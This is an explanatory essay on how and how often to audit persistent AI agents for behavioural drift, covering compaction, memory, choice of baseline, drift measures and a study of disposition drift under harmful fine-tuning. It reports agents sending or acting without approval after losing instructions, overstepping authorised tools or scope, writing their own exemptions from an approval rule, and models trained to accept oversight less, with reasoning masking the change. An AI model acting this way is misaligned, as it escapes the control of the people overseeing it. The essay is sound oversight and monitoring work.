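# How often, and against what baseline, to audit persistent AI agents for drift

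## Persistent agents, drift and the parts of an audit

A persistent agent is an AI system that acts over many tasks or sessions and carries stored state from one to the next. It runs on a model, usually a large language model, whose parameters stay fixed until the developer updates them. The agent also keeps conversation records, notes, rules and connections to other software. It draws on this material in later work, so its behaviour can change after it has passed its tests even if nobody has changed the model.

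*Drift* is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour relative to a stated baseline, beyond its ordinary run-to-run variation. The *baseline* is the point of comparison, such as the agent as it was at launch. An *audit* is a deliberate check of the agent's behaviour or stored state against a baseline, as distinct from continuous logging, and the *cadence* is the rule for when audits happen. No known study has compared outcomes for matched agents audited on different cadences, so advice on how often to audit rests on partial evidence, some of it closer to argument than to measurement.

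Many agents in use are not persistent in this sense. Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, calls them session-bounded because the software discards or heavily compresses the context when the conversation ends. Someone who works with one agent for months needs it to behave predictably from session to session, and Brady argues that adding memory alone does not provide this. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, distinguish stateful agents, which preserve information across turns; adaptive agents, which also revise it based on experience; and self-evolving agents, which make such revisions within their own running loop. "Persistent agent" covers all three, provided the information lasts from one task to the next.

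### What the agent stores

A model can access the past only through its context, the text (instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions) that the surrounding software gives it at each step. When a long job nears the context's maximum length, most agent software uses *compaction*, which replaces the context with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes a test in which a research agent read eight long documents and the software compacted the session into about 2,800 tokens (word fragments). The summary kept all three main facts that the guide checked for, but none of three figures from appendix tables.

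Losing an instruction does more harm than losing an appendix figure that the agent can look up again, because an instruction given in conversation may exist nowhere else. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that compaction drops instructions about how to work far more often than descriptions of what to build. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives a reason to expect losses to accumulate. The software writes a summary before the next request arrives, so it cannot tailor the summary to that request, and each later compaction starts from the output of earlier ones.

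*Memory* is information that the agent's software keeps outside the context and brings back into it later. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, describes a fairly typical arrangement. People write instruction files, and the agent writes its own notes on the user's preferences, corrections it has received, current projects and where to find things. At the start of each conversation, the software loads the first 200 lines of the index to these notes, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is less. The agent opens the detailed notes only when it needs them, so one note may affect every session while another goes unread for weeks. Chen and colleagues also distinguish storage from influence, since a stored item can have no effect until it is retrieved. There is good evidence that memory changes agents' behaviour. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), for example,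 biased memories degraded models' tool use much more than neutral ones did.

Some of an agent's notes record facts, such as "This client has moved to Leeds", and others set rules, such as "confirm changes of appointment at once". The agent may go on to apply a rule in cases nobody had in mind when it wrote the note. Neither kind of note guarantees how the agent will behave. Anthropic's documentation describes both instruction files and notes as context that the model tries to follow, and recommends using code to block an action outright.

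Tools are the programs that the agent can call, such as a mail client, a calendar or a search engine. They determine what it can do and what it can see.

Systems differ a good deal in how much of this history they keep. Brady's system has ten stores, including facts, past cases with their outcomes, planned tasks and e-mail. It only adds records, so an operator can trace any fact to the moment that produced it. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, so an auditor who comes after that may find a rule in the notes without the conversation that produced it.

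### An office assistant from January to July

Suppose a small accounting firm installs an assistant with access to its mail and calendar. In January the staff write an instruction file, test the assistant with fifty requests, and are satisfied with the results. Through February it gathers notes on clients. One pays late, another prefers phone calls, and a third prefers morning meetings. Most of these notes make the assistant better at its job.

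In March, the office manager tells the assistant during a long session that nothing should go out to clients without approval. Some hours later, the software compacts the session into a summary. The summary records that the assistant is answering questions about tax returns and has fourteen left, but it omits the instruction about approval. The assistant then starts sending its replies without approval.

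Something very close to this happened to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta (*Incident 1542* in the AI Incident Database). Yue asked an agent to suggest which e-mails it would delete and to do nothing until told. By Yue's account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, this had worked well on a toy inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction". Wang, Zhang and colleagues have since reproduced the pattern in a laboratory version of the task (*Lost in Context Compaction*, 2026).

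The manager moves the approval rule into the instruction file. This is a sensible repair if the software reloads that file after each compaction, as Claude Code does with its main instruction file. In April the manager approves a dozen appointment changes without editing any of them, and the assistant writes itself a note that appointment changes need no approval. In May the calendar program's supplier changes it so that saving an entry also sends the client an invitation. In June the provider updates the model. By then the filing season has ended, and the mail contains fewer routine questions and more disputes over fees. In July a client in one of those disputes receives a message that nobody at the firm had seen, rescheduling a meeting.

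### Four sources of change

The July message could have come from the model, the stored state, the incoming work or the surrounding tools. Chen and colleagues use a similar division when they write the agent at step *t* as

A*ₜ* = (Θ*ₜ*, M*ₜ*, T*ₜ*, W*ₜ*),

where Θ is the model, M the memory and context, T the tools and skills, and W the workflow that connects them. The outside environment, which includes users' requests, stands apart as E*ₜ*. For the firm's purposes T and W belong together as surrounding tools, and the assistant's own rules count as stored state.

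The model behind a single name can change several times a year. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records new versions of "chat-latest" on August 6, October 7 and November 24. OpenAI recommends other models for production use, and a firm can choose one that stays fixed, but only until OpenAI retires it. Under OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. An agent that lasts for years will eventually have to change models.

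Changes to the surrounding software can produce the same impression even when the model hasn't changed. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three causes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had repeatedly deleted the record of the model's earlier reasoning, and the standing instructions had a new line requiring brevity. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

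Changes in the incoming work need separate treatment because they can alter the results even when the agent stays the same. If disputes are harder than routine questions, the assistant's average quality falls in June even though it would answer any given letter as it would have in January. Auditors can remove this effect with a *probe set*, a fixed collection of test inputs that they give the agent at every audit. However, the probe set stops being representative as the incoming work changes.

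To find which source is responsible, the firm would change one and keep the others fixed. It could send the same request to the same model with the January notes and then with the July notes, or use the same notes with the old model and then the new one. To do this, it needs a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the agent's memory and context that it can test without disturbing the running assistant. It also needs to compare the models before the provider retires the old one. The four sources also interact. The note about appointments may have been harmless under the old model because that model read it narrowly, in which case neither the note nor the update alone explains the July message.

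### Why the January test does not settle July

The fifty test requests measured A₀, an assistant with an empty memory, short conversations and January's software. In July the firm is relying on a different combination of the three. More January tests would have measured A₀ more precisely but would not have reproduced the conditions that caused the trouble, because a short test never triggers compaction and an empty memory contains no self-written rules. Yue's toy inbox was a test of this kind.

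Testing each change as it arrives is not always enough either. Anthropic tested the line about brevity internally for several weeks and saw no decline, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one test. Improvements are also a reason to test again. After OpenAI fixed an image-handling bug in September 2026, it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

Persistent agents do not inevitably decline. Salle and colleagues found that for the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to judge, task scores hardly depended on how early compaction began. The launch test also remains useful as a record of how the agent behaved at a known moment. If the firm has saved the requests, answers and settings, it can compare later results with that record.

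### Chance, learning and drift

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can answer the same request well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. Suppose the assistant has a constant 5 per cent chance of breaking the approval rule on each request. In twenty independent tests, it has a 36 per cent chance of no violations and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. A clean audit in May followed by two violations in June is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has changed. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* averages five trials per condition for this reason. Anthropic's engineers reported that the first complaints about Claude Code were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

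Learning is harder to distinguish from drift than chance is, because more testing doesn't help. The assistant that telephones a client who dislikes e-mail has made a lasting change since January. This is drift if the baseline is the January version, but it may not be if the baseline is the written rules. The audit can establish that behaviour has departed from the baseline, but somebody at the firm has to decide whether the change is welcome and, if so, amend the baseline to include it.

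Software cannot yet make that decision reliably. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes telling drift from a legitimate update as an open problem. If a user moves house, for example, a system that rejects whatever contradicts its stored facts will keep the wrong address. A useful question from Chen and colleagues is whether, after each change, the agent uses a piece of information for longer, with more authority or over a wider range than the conditions under which it was valid. The April note fails on range, because a dozen approvals of ordinary appointments are weak evidence about a client who is disputing a bill. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, expects most trouble in self-modifying agents to come from updates that are reasonable one at a time but add up to behaviour that nobody authorised.

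### What can drift

*Task quality* is the most familiar case. Lam and colleagues describe agents that save a convoluted workaround as a procedure and keep using it after a simpler way exists. *Adherence to rules* can fall while task quality stays high, as when the assistant writes excellent letters but sends them without approval. *Goals* shift when the agent starts to pursue something other than its original instructions, such as clearing the inbox instead of looking after clients. *Manner* covers tone, length and caution, and it matters because people will check an assistant less if it stops expressing doubt.

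The *accuracy of memory* can decay in two ways. A fact may go out of date, or repeated summarising may distort it. Lam and colleagues give the example of a liking for mildly spicy food that becomes, after a few rewritings, a love of very spicy food. Similarly, the accounting firm's client who prefers mornings "if possible" could end up in the notes as available only in the mornings. Such an error has no effect until the agent next books a meeting, so an audit may need to examine the stored state as well as the behaviour. Even then, Tallam points out, a reviewer can see what an agent has stored without knowing how strongly it will affect later decisions.

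### When to look, what to compare with, what to measure and who judges

An audit cadence can be set in days, completed tasks or changes to the agent. *Scheduled* audits happen at fixed intervals, *random* audits at unpredictable times, and *event-triggered* audits after a specified change or warning sign. The choice affects the *detection delay*, the time from the start of drift to the audit that detects it. Elapsed time is a poor measure of how much has changed between audits. The "chat-latest" replacements came 62 and then 48 days apart, so a firm using that name and auditing every three months could see a single change in score after two model replacements.

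Lam and colleagues give a simple model for counting steps instead. If each rewriting of memory adds an error of at most *ε*, the error can reach *Tε* after *T* rewritings. Checking the memory against the original records every *N* rewritings, and correcting it, keeps the accumulated error to about *Nε*, however long the agent runs. This result requires the correction to be nearly complete, and it applies only to what the agent has stored, which is just one influence on what it does.

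Which changes deserve the closest watch? Tallam scores each part of an agent by

*g* = *μc*(1 − *r*) / (*o* + *ε*),

where *μ* is how often the part changes, *c* how strongly it affects later behaviour, *r* how easily people can reverse it and *o* how easily they can observe it; *ε* here is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. An agent's written description of itself changes most often in Tallam's example but scores only 0.02, because anyone can read and restore it. Memory scores 0.61, and changes to the model's own parameters 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs to illustrate the idea, so the ranking is an argument and not a finding. It does support a practical conclusion, that the cadence should follow the deepest part of the agent that is still changing. For the accounting firm that means the notes, even though the instruction file is far easier to review.

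What counts as drift depends on the baseline. The main candidates are the agent's launch version, its written rules, the same model without its accumulated memory, and the agent's recent behavior. What to measure depends on which problems the firm is worried about. The firm can check the mail log to see whether a message went out before anyone approved it, but someone has to read the messages to notice a decline in tact.

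That reader is the *judge*, the model or person that scores the agent's behaviour in an audit. Judges can change too, since people grow tired or lenient and a provider can update a judging model just as it updates the assistant. *Judge drift* is a growing mismatch between the judge's scores and the intended standard, whether the judge, the cases or the standard has changed. If the firm had used one provider's model both to write its letters and to grade them, the June update could have changed both the writing and the grading, and a steady score would have been little evidence that the letters were unchanged. The firm can check for judge drift with an *anchor set*, a fixed set of items with stored human scores that the judge scores again at regular intervals.

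## The choice of baseline: launch version, written rules, memory-free copy or recent past

In July the accounting firm's assistant calls clients more often than it did in January, sends some messages that nobody approved, and behaves almost exactly as it did in June. Whether it has drifted depends on which baseline the firm compares it with. There are six possible baselines, and each requires the firm to have kept something different.

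### The launch version

An auditor who compares the assistant in July with its launch version from January sees all the change in between, however slowly it arrived. The comparison cannot separate the four sources of change or distinguish learning from decline, and it misses any fault present at launch. For example, if the assistant ignored the approval rule on 5 per cent of requests in January and still does in July, the comparison shows no drift.

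To use this baseline, the firm needs the scores, the instruction file, and the saved requests and settings, with several answers to each request. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. The number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs was 0.24 for one model and 0.09 for the other. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new answer. A firm that saved only one answer in January therefore can't tell whether a different answer in July reflects a change in the assistant. It should save several runs of each request before the provider retires the model.

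### The last approved version

Suppose the firm retests the assistant after the June model update, accepts the results, and compares later behaviour with that version. This narrows the possible causes of any new problem, because the baseline already includes whatever changed before the retest. This baseline suits a firm that makes deliberate changes and wants to know whether anything else has changed since the last one.

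The weakness of this baseline is that it includes everything the approver accepted, even what they didn't notice. Tallam's series of individually reasonable updates could pass this way, one approval at a time. The firm needs a snapshot of the approved assistant, including its notes, and a record of what the approver examined. If somebody merely installed an update and nothing went wrong, that version counts as a previous version, not an approved one.

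### Written rules

An auditor who uses written rules as the baseline doesn't need an earlier version of the agent. For example, if nothing may go to clients without approval, the auditor can count the messages in the mail log that broke this rule. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) takes this approach to agents that use tools over many steps, and counts the times they went beyond the data, tools, scope or time they were authorized to use. These departures were mostly repeatable. On tasks where an agent overstepped at least once in four runs, it did so in about 83 to 86 per cent of runs on average.

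Auditing against the written rules catches a fault that was present at launch, which a comparison with the launch version cannot. A breach doesn't show that the agent has changed, though, because it may have behaved this way all along. To establish drift, the auditor needs dated counts of breaches from several audits. The auditor also needs dated copies of the rules, since a rule that the manager rewrote in March is a poor standard for a message sent in February.

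Rules cover only what somebody thought to write down. The assistant could become curt with elderly clients, or start recommending the most expensive service to everyone, without breaking a rule. A vague rule such as "be considerate" leaves the judge to decide what it means in each case.

### A memory-free copy

A memory-free copy is the same model, given the same input without the accumulated memory. If the July assistant sends an unapproved message and its memory-free copy asks for approval first, the notes are probably responsible. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs and counts a violation as memory-induced only if the run with memory is unsafe, the matching run without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved.

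The third condition matters because paired runs can differ by chance. Suppose an agent's memory has no effect, and the agent breaks a rule on 5 per cent of requests with or without memory. By chance alone, 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75 per cent, of the pairs will combine an unsafe run with memory and a safe run without. Tracing the content removes most of these pairs. Where tracing is impossible, the auditor can also count the opposite pairs, safe with memory and unsafe without, and subtract them from the first count.

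The main advantage of using a memory-free copy as the baseline is that it accounts for changes in the incoming work. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an e-mail agent through a mailbox from the energy company Enron, covering the period before its collapse. Violations increased both with and without memory because the mail itself was becoming more sensitive. A comparison with launch would have made the whole increase look like a change in the agent.

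A difference between the two copies isn't necessarily a fault, because memory is supposed to change what the agent does. The memory-free copy, for example, will e-mail a client who prefers the telephone. *The Memory Trap* (2026) avoids this problem by using test tasks where the right behaviour doesn't depend on memory, so any harmful difference must come from applying an old lesson too widely. The firm could do the same by testing both copies on a letter about a disputed fee, which needs approval whatever the notes say about appointments.

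Comparison with a memory-free copy may not reveal deterioration caused by a change of model, because both copies run on the new model and could get worse together while the gap between them stays the same. The memory-free copy is also not simple to produce. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' skills, starts every memory-free run in a new session and a new workspace, shares no history, cache or memory storage between runs, and writes nothing back afterwards. An ordinary "new chat" may not meet several of these conditions, particularly if the software loads project notes automatically. The firm should keep the instruction file in both copies, or it will measure the effect of losing its own rules as well as the notes. It needs a snapshot of the present memory and a way to run the copy without it, but no archive from January.

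### Neutral text of the same length

Removing a long history changes two things, what the model has read and how much it has read. To separate them, an auditor can replace the history with meaningless text of equal length. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, do this for long coding sessions, using filler in the style of "lorem ipsum" that matches the real session in number of characters and arrangement of turns. They put each question to a snapshot of the session, which they then discard. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it keeps the assistant's usual manner, and the drift gap is

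Δ = (1/|*P*|) Σ (*J*_filler − *J*_real),

where *P* is the probe set, the sum runs over its questions, and *J* is the mean score for a question under each kind of context. A positive gap means that the real session moved the agent further from its usual manner than the filler did.

The subtraction removes the effect of length, which the firm may also care about. If an assistant forgets its rules whenever the context is long, it will forget them with filler too, and the subtraction will hide the problem. Running all three versions (no history, filler and real history) separates the effect of length from the effect of real history. The gap also cannot be attributed to the particular session's content, because Ding and colleagues found that unrelated real sessions shifted the assistant's manner about as much.

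Even irrelevant filler text may change how an agent behaves. In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (2026), irrelevant padding made a simulated driver merge more safely than no memory did, and the differences between fillers were larger than the claimed benefit of memory. An auditor should therefore use several fillers and store them with the results, the snapshot and the model's settings. This is probably not worth the effort for a small firm. It is more useful to a developer who has already found a difference between the agent and its memory-free copy and wants to find the cause.

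### A rolling window of recent behaviour

The recent past is the easiest baseline to obtain, because the logs already contain it. Statisticians who study *concept drift*, a change in the process that generates a stream of data, have long examined the choice between fixed and moving references. In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) distinguish a fixed window, which keeps the same sample until someone resets it; a growing window, which keeps its starting point and adds new data; and a sliding window, which moves forward at a constant size. A baseline drawn from the recent past is a sliding window. It shows sudden changes well and adjusts automatically to a new season or a new kind of client.

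It can also miss a steady decline altogether. Suppose the assistant breaks the approval rule on 2 per cent of requests in launch week (week 0), and the rate rises by half a percentage point every week. The firm knows each week's rate exactly and raises an alarm when the current rate exceeds the baseline by 3 percentage points.

The gap from the launch version is 0.5*t* points in week *t*, so it reaches 3 points in week 6. The gap from the mean of the previous four weeks is the average of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 points, or 1.25. It stays at 1.25 from week 4 onward, so the alarm never sounds, even though the assistant is breaking the rule on 12 per cent of requests by week 20.

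| Baseline | Gap in week *t* (points) | First alarm | Violation rate at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch week | 0.5*t* | Week 6 | 5% |
| Previous four weeks | 1.25 | Never | – |
| Four weeks, after skipping the latest four | 3.25 | Week 8 | 6% |
| All earlier weeks | 0.25(*t* + 1) | Week 11 | 7.5% |

In general, if the rate rises by *s* points a week and the window covers the previous *k* weeks, the gap settles at *s*(*k* + 1)/2. With a four-week window and a 3-point threshold, a steady rise of less than 1.2 points a week is never detected. Checking more often doesn't help, because the gap is the same at every check. A longer window helps, and so does leaving a space between the window and the present, a method that *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) describes for gradual changes. According to the survey, the space is hard to choose, and a poor choice misses some drifts.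 In the example, a four-week space catches a rise of 0.5 points a week but misses a rise of 0.4, which produces a gap of only 2.6 points.

A sudden change sets off the alarm, but the alarm then stops even if the change persists. If the rate jumps from 2 to 6 per cent in week 10 and stays there, the gap against the previous four weeks is 4 points, then 3, then 2, and by week 14 it is zero. If the firm doesn't act in the first fortnight, 6 per cent will soon become its baseline.

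### Amazon's case against a frozen baseline

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends rolling baselines. Its *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises customers to collect two to four weeks of measurements for each agent and then keep updating them, using weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer windows for stable ones. AWS argues that normal behaviour shifts as an agent matures, so a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". People stop reading alarms that they get every day. A post on AWS's security blog also calls for "living baselines that adapt as agents evolve".

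The arithmetic above supports this argument and the opposite one equally well. The figure that starts at 2 per cent and rises half a point a week could instead be the share of clients whom the assistant telephones, which grows as it learns who dislikes e-mail. The launch baseline would then raise a false alarm in week 6 and every week after that, while the rolling baseline would correctly raise none. The numbers are the same as for unapproved messages, but the firm wanted the rate of those messages to be as near zero as possible and never wanted a particular rate of telephone calls.

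AWS mostly proposes baseline measurements of the first sort, such as how often an agent chooses each tool, how many reasoning steps it takes and how often it passes a case to a person. A moving reference makes sense for these. But on the same page AWS warns against fixed thresholds that miss gradual drift adding up to a significant change, and a short rolling window has the same defect. If an intruder altered an agent's behaviour slowly enough, those changes would also become part of the baseline.

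Other AWS guidance allows more than one baseline. *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* distinguishes a system's trend in operation from the criteria it had to meet for release. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* combines adaptive baselines for an agent's activity with separate alarms on quality and safety scores for its work.

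### Fixed safety rules and re-approved task behaviour

One reply to Amazon's objection is to keep two baselines. The firm compares adherence to its safety rules with a fixed standard that doesn't change with experience. It compares ordinary task behaviour with the last approved version, which it renews from time to time, keeping a dated record each time.

It works well for the approval rule. The standard is still zero unapproved messages, the launch rate of 2 per cent is still on file, and the alarm sounds in week 6. The number of false alarms should also stay manageable, because the count of unapproved messages does not change when the agent learns to telephone a client.

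For task behaviour, the result depends on how the firm renews the baseline. Suppose the rising figure is now the share of letters with a mistake in them, and the manager approves a new baseline every four weeks. The gap grows to 2 points before each renewal, then returns to zero. By week 20 the assistant makes mistakes in 12 per cent of its letters and no alarm has sounded. Re-approval on these terms is a rolling window that moves in four-week jumps. The firm can fix this by showing the approver the launch figure too. At the second renewal, in week 8, the manager would then see that the rate has risen from 2 to 6 per cent, and would have to accept or reject the whole rise.

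Safety is also harder to separate from task behaviour than it seems. The assistant's April note, that appointment changes need no approval, is an exception to a safety rule, though it could be mistaken for a minor improvement in efficiency. To catch such cases, a firm can sort changes by the worst thing they could permit, so that any change affecting approval, payments or confidential information is checked against the fixed standard.

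A fixed standard can change, but only when somebody amends the rule. If the manager decides that routine appointment changes may go out unseen, the firm rewrites the rule, dates it and tests the assistant against the new text. The assistant's practice of sending them unseen since April does not justify the amendment. The firm should also add new probes, since January's don't cover a calendar program that sends invitations by itself. It should keep the old ones, because replacing them would break the comparison with launch. All this is a proposal based on arithmetic and worked cases. AWS's separation of operating trends from release criteria gives it some practical support, but it has not been tested in a trial.

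### Measuring the distance from a baseline

After choosing a baseline, the auditor has to measure how far the agent has moved from it. The simplest measure is the difference in violation rates on a probe set, such as 5 per cent of requests handled without approval against 2 per cent at baseline. This is easy to understand, and a rise is bad by definition because somebody has already defined what counts as a violation. But it misses any behaviour that the definition leaves out.

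A broader measure compares the whole distribution of the agent's actions. If *p*ᵢ is the share of action *i* in the baseline and *q*ᵢ its share now, the total variation distance is

*TV* = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|.

Suppose that in January the assistant asked for approval in 90 of 100 test cases and sent the message directly in 10, and that in July the figures are 80 and 20. The distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The distance would also be 0.1 if the assistant had gone from 80 and 20 to 90 and 10, which the firm would welcome. The formula gives the same result whichever distribution comes first, so it doesn't show whether the assistant's behavior improved or got worse.

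A distance of 0.1 is hard to interpret on its own because, as Hinder and colleagues point out, raw distances depend on both the method and the data. They need converting to a common scale. One way is to mix the January and July actions together, divide them at random into two groups, compute the distance between the groups, and repeat this many times. If random division seldom produces a distance as large as 0.1, chance is a poor explanation for the difference between January and July. This test addresses whether the agent has changed, but not whether the change matters.

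*Embedding distance* applies the same idea to meaning. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Lam and colleagues define the drift of an agent's memory after *T* updates as

*δ*(*M*_T, *K*_true) = 1 − sim(*E*(*M*_T), *E*(*K*_true)),

where *M*_T is the memory, *K*_true is what the memory ought to contain, *E* is a fixed embedding model and sim is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones score near 1. Nobody has the ideal *K*_true, so in practice an unalterable log of the agent's original observations takes its place.

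Lam and colleagues call this a proxy, a fair description because an embedding model may place sentences with opposite meanings close together. "Appointment changes need approval" and "appointment changes need no approval" share a subject and nearly all their words, but only the second permits unapproved changes. Completely rewording the first sentence could move it further, even if its meaning stayed the same. Measures that count shared words are cruder still. Nicholson notes that they register harmless paraphrase as drift and can miss a subtle shift in meaning.

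The wording of the reference also matters a good deal. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a warning system for coding agents that compares each user request with short descriptions of good and bad conduct. It scores the request rather than the agent's reply, so it predicts trouble more than it measures it. When the descriptions were maxims, such as "verify before claiming done", the system had a 51 per cent chance of correctly ranking a random good case against a random bad one, no better than guessing. Rewriting the maxims as first-person descriptions of concrete tasks raised this to 79 per cent with the embedding model unchanged. Two auditors using the same software on the same agent could therefore get very different results if they phrased their baselines differently.

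A measurable change from the baseline need not be harmful. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) reports that two versions of an added software layer moved agents' behaviour about 5 per cent from the baseline on average, while the task success rate was 74.4 and 74.6 per cent, against 74.7 without the layer. Conversely, a single harmful action, such as an unapproved message to a client in a dispute, would barely change a distribution of several thousand actions. Distance is therefore better for deciding which transcripts to read than for deciding whether to switch the agent off. It also helps to keep the measures separate, because in an average, greater accuracy can cancel out worse adherence to rules. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) recommends this, proposing a dated profile of an agent's traits in place of a single score.

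### Who may change a baseline, and on what evidence

Changing the baseline is the easiest way to make an alarm stop, so the person who receives the alarms should not be allowed to change it alone. The agent should have no part in the decision either, because in April the assistant drew its own conclusions from a dozen uneventful approvals.

At the accounting firm, the partner responsible for client confidentiality could be in charge of the safety rules, while the office manager approves changes in task behaviour and a colleague countersigns. AWS recommends that several people authorise an agent's return to work after a security incident. Accepting a new baseline is a similar decision, because it also means judging the agent's current state fit for use.

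The evidence should include repeated runs of the same probes on the old and new versions, the differences from both the launch version and the last approved version, and a sample of transcripts read by someone who did not know which version produced them. The approver should also know what caused the change, or at least record that nobody does. AWS advises keeping the final thresholds and their reasons in the release documents for later audit. For a persistent agent, the entry should also identify the snapshot, probe set, model and judge, because an auditor cannot repeat the comparison from the scores alone.

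Software can do part of the check. Wang's system tests every proposed revision of its reference descriptions, accepts one only if the ranking score improves by more than 0.005, and keeps a tamper-evident log. The log is worth copying, but the threshold is too lenient. The test has 50 good and 50 bad cases, which make 2,500 pairs, so a single good case that moves past 13 bad ones raises the score by 0.0052, enough for the revision to be accepted. A firm with only fifty probes would have the same problem, and should not let a small improvement in the score replace its baseline automatically.

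## Measurement studies: how small a change an audit can detect

If the firm audits its assistant in July and finds no change since January, that is reassuring only if the audit could have detected a change large enough to matter. Drift researchers seldom report how large a change they could have missed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) borrows the way laboratories check a scale, by weighing one object twice and then weighing objects of known weight.

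### Kaplan's instrument

Kaplan tested two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it replies, and Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly. Thirty questions were about self-interest, such as whether the model would turn down access or resources its task didn't need, and thirty were about oversight, meaning whether it would accept being stopped or modified. A separate model wrote six versions of each question, making 180 probes per topic. Because answers to versions of the same question tend to agree, Kaplan treated each question, rather than each probe, as an independent observation. Another 35 probes were harmful requests from a public benchmark. Another language model, the classifier, labelled each reply as aligned or not.

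A *null test* compares a model with itself. Kaplan had 40 versions of the models answer every probe twice, so any difference between the two rounds was noise. On self-interest, the rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the average difference was 0.6. The 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Results for the same model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is a good reason to run the baseline and the current version side by side.

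A few null runs are not enough to show that an alarm's false-alarm rate is low, though. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, calculates that if an alarm does not go off in two null runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78 per cent. After twelve null runs without an alarm, the upper limit is 22 per cent.

To produce drift of known strength, Kaplan replaced a chosen share of the correct answers to 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful ones, then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on the result. Kaplan compared each model with a copy fine-tuned only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself. With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained only on harmful answers gave the aligned answer on self-interest 12 percentage points less often than the copy trained on correct ones (95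 per cent interval 8 to 17).

Kaplan measured how much of the noise came from the classifier and how much from the models. When the classifier scored 600 replies a second time, it gave 98.5 per cent of them the same label. In the self-interest comparisons, the classifier accounted for 2 to 16 per cent of the variability and the models' randomness for 73 to 96 per cent. An auditor in this position gains more from asking extra questions than from using a better classifier, particularly if, as Kaplan argues, the errors of an unchanged classifier cancel out in the comparison.

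The smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80 per cent of the time was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, whose answers varied little because about 95 per cent of them were aligned. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, and 11 to 23 points on the 35 harmful requests. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions.

Kaplan also bounds how large the change could be for every finding of "no change". Training on 75 per cent harmful answers moved Qwen by −1.2 points with reasoning on, with a 90 per cent interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so a drift of more than about 3 points is unlikely. Training on 25 per cent harmful answers moved it by −4.7 points with reasoning off, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3. Neither change was statistically significant, but the second result is compatible with a fall of 9 points. An auditor who reported both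 as "no significant drift" would hide that the first result is fairly good and the second is very uncertain.

### Drift that disappears in an average

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader set of 282 probes covering seven kinds of behaviour. The overall aligned rate fell by 2.6 points after wholly harmful training, well within the noise. But self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the change in acceptance of oversight was only borderline significant.

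If the seven topics count equally and five stay the same, falls of 18 and 16 points in the other two lower the average by 34/7, or 4.9 points. The interval around Kaplan's overall score extended about 5 points on either side, so even that fall could have been mistaken for noise. Small rises in other topics made the actual fall even smaller.

Splitting the score by topic gives an auditor who checks seven topics seven chances of a false alarm, and the largest fall is often partly due to luck. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the two topics that had moved most. Self-interest fell 12 points on the new questions, compared with 18 on the original ones.

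### Drift that reasoning hides

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist harmful training until nearly all the training data was harmful. Kaplan then switched reasoning off and gave the same models the same probes. The table shows the change in the aligned rate on self-interest, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
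| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

In a separate run at 75 per cent harmful, 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the drift from 21 points to 5. Reading the reasoning would not have exposed the change either, because fewer than 2 per cent of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer.

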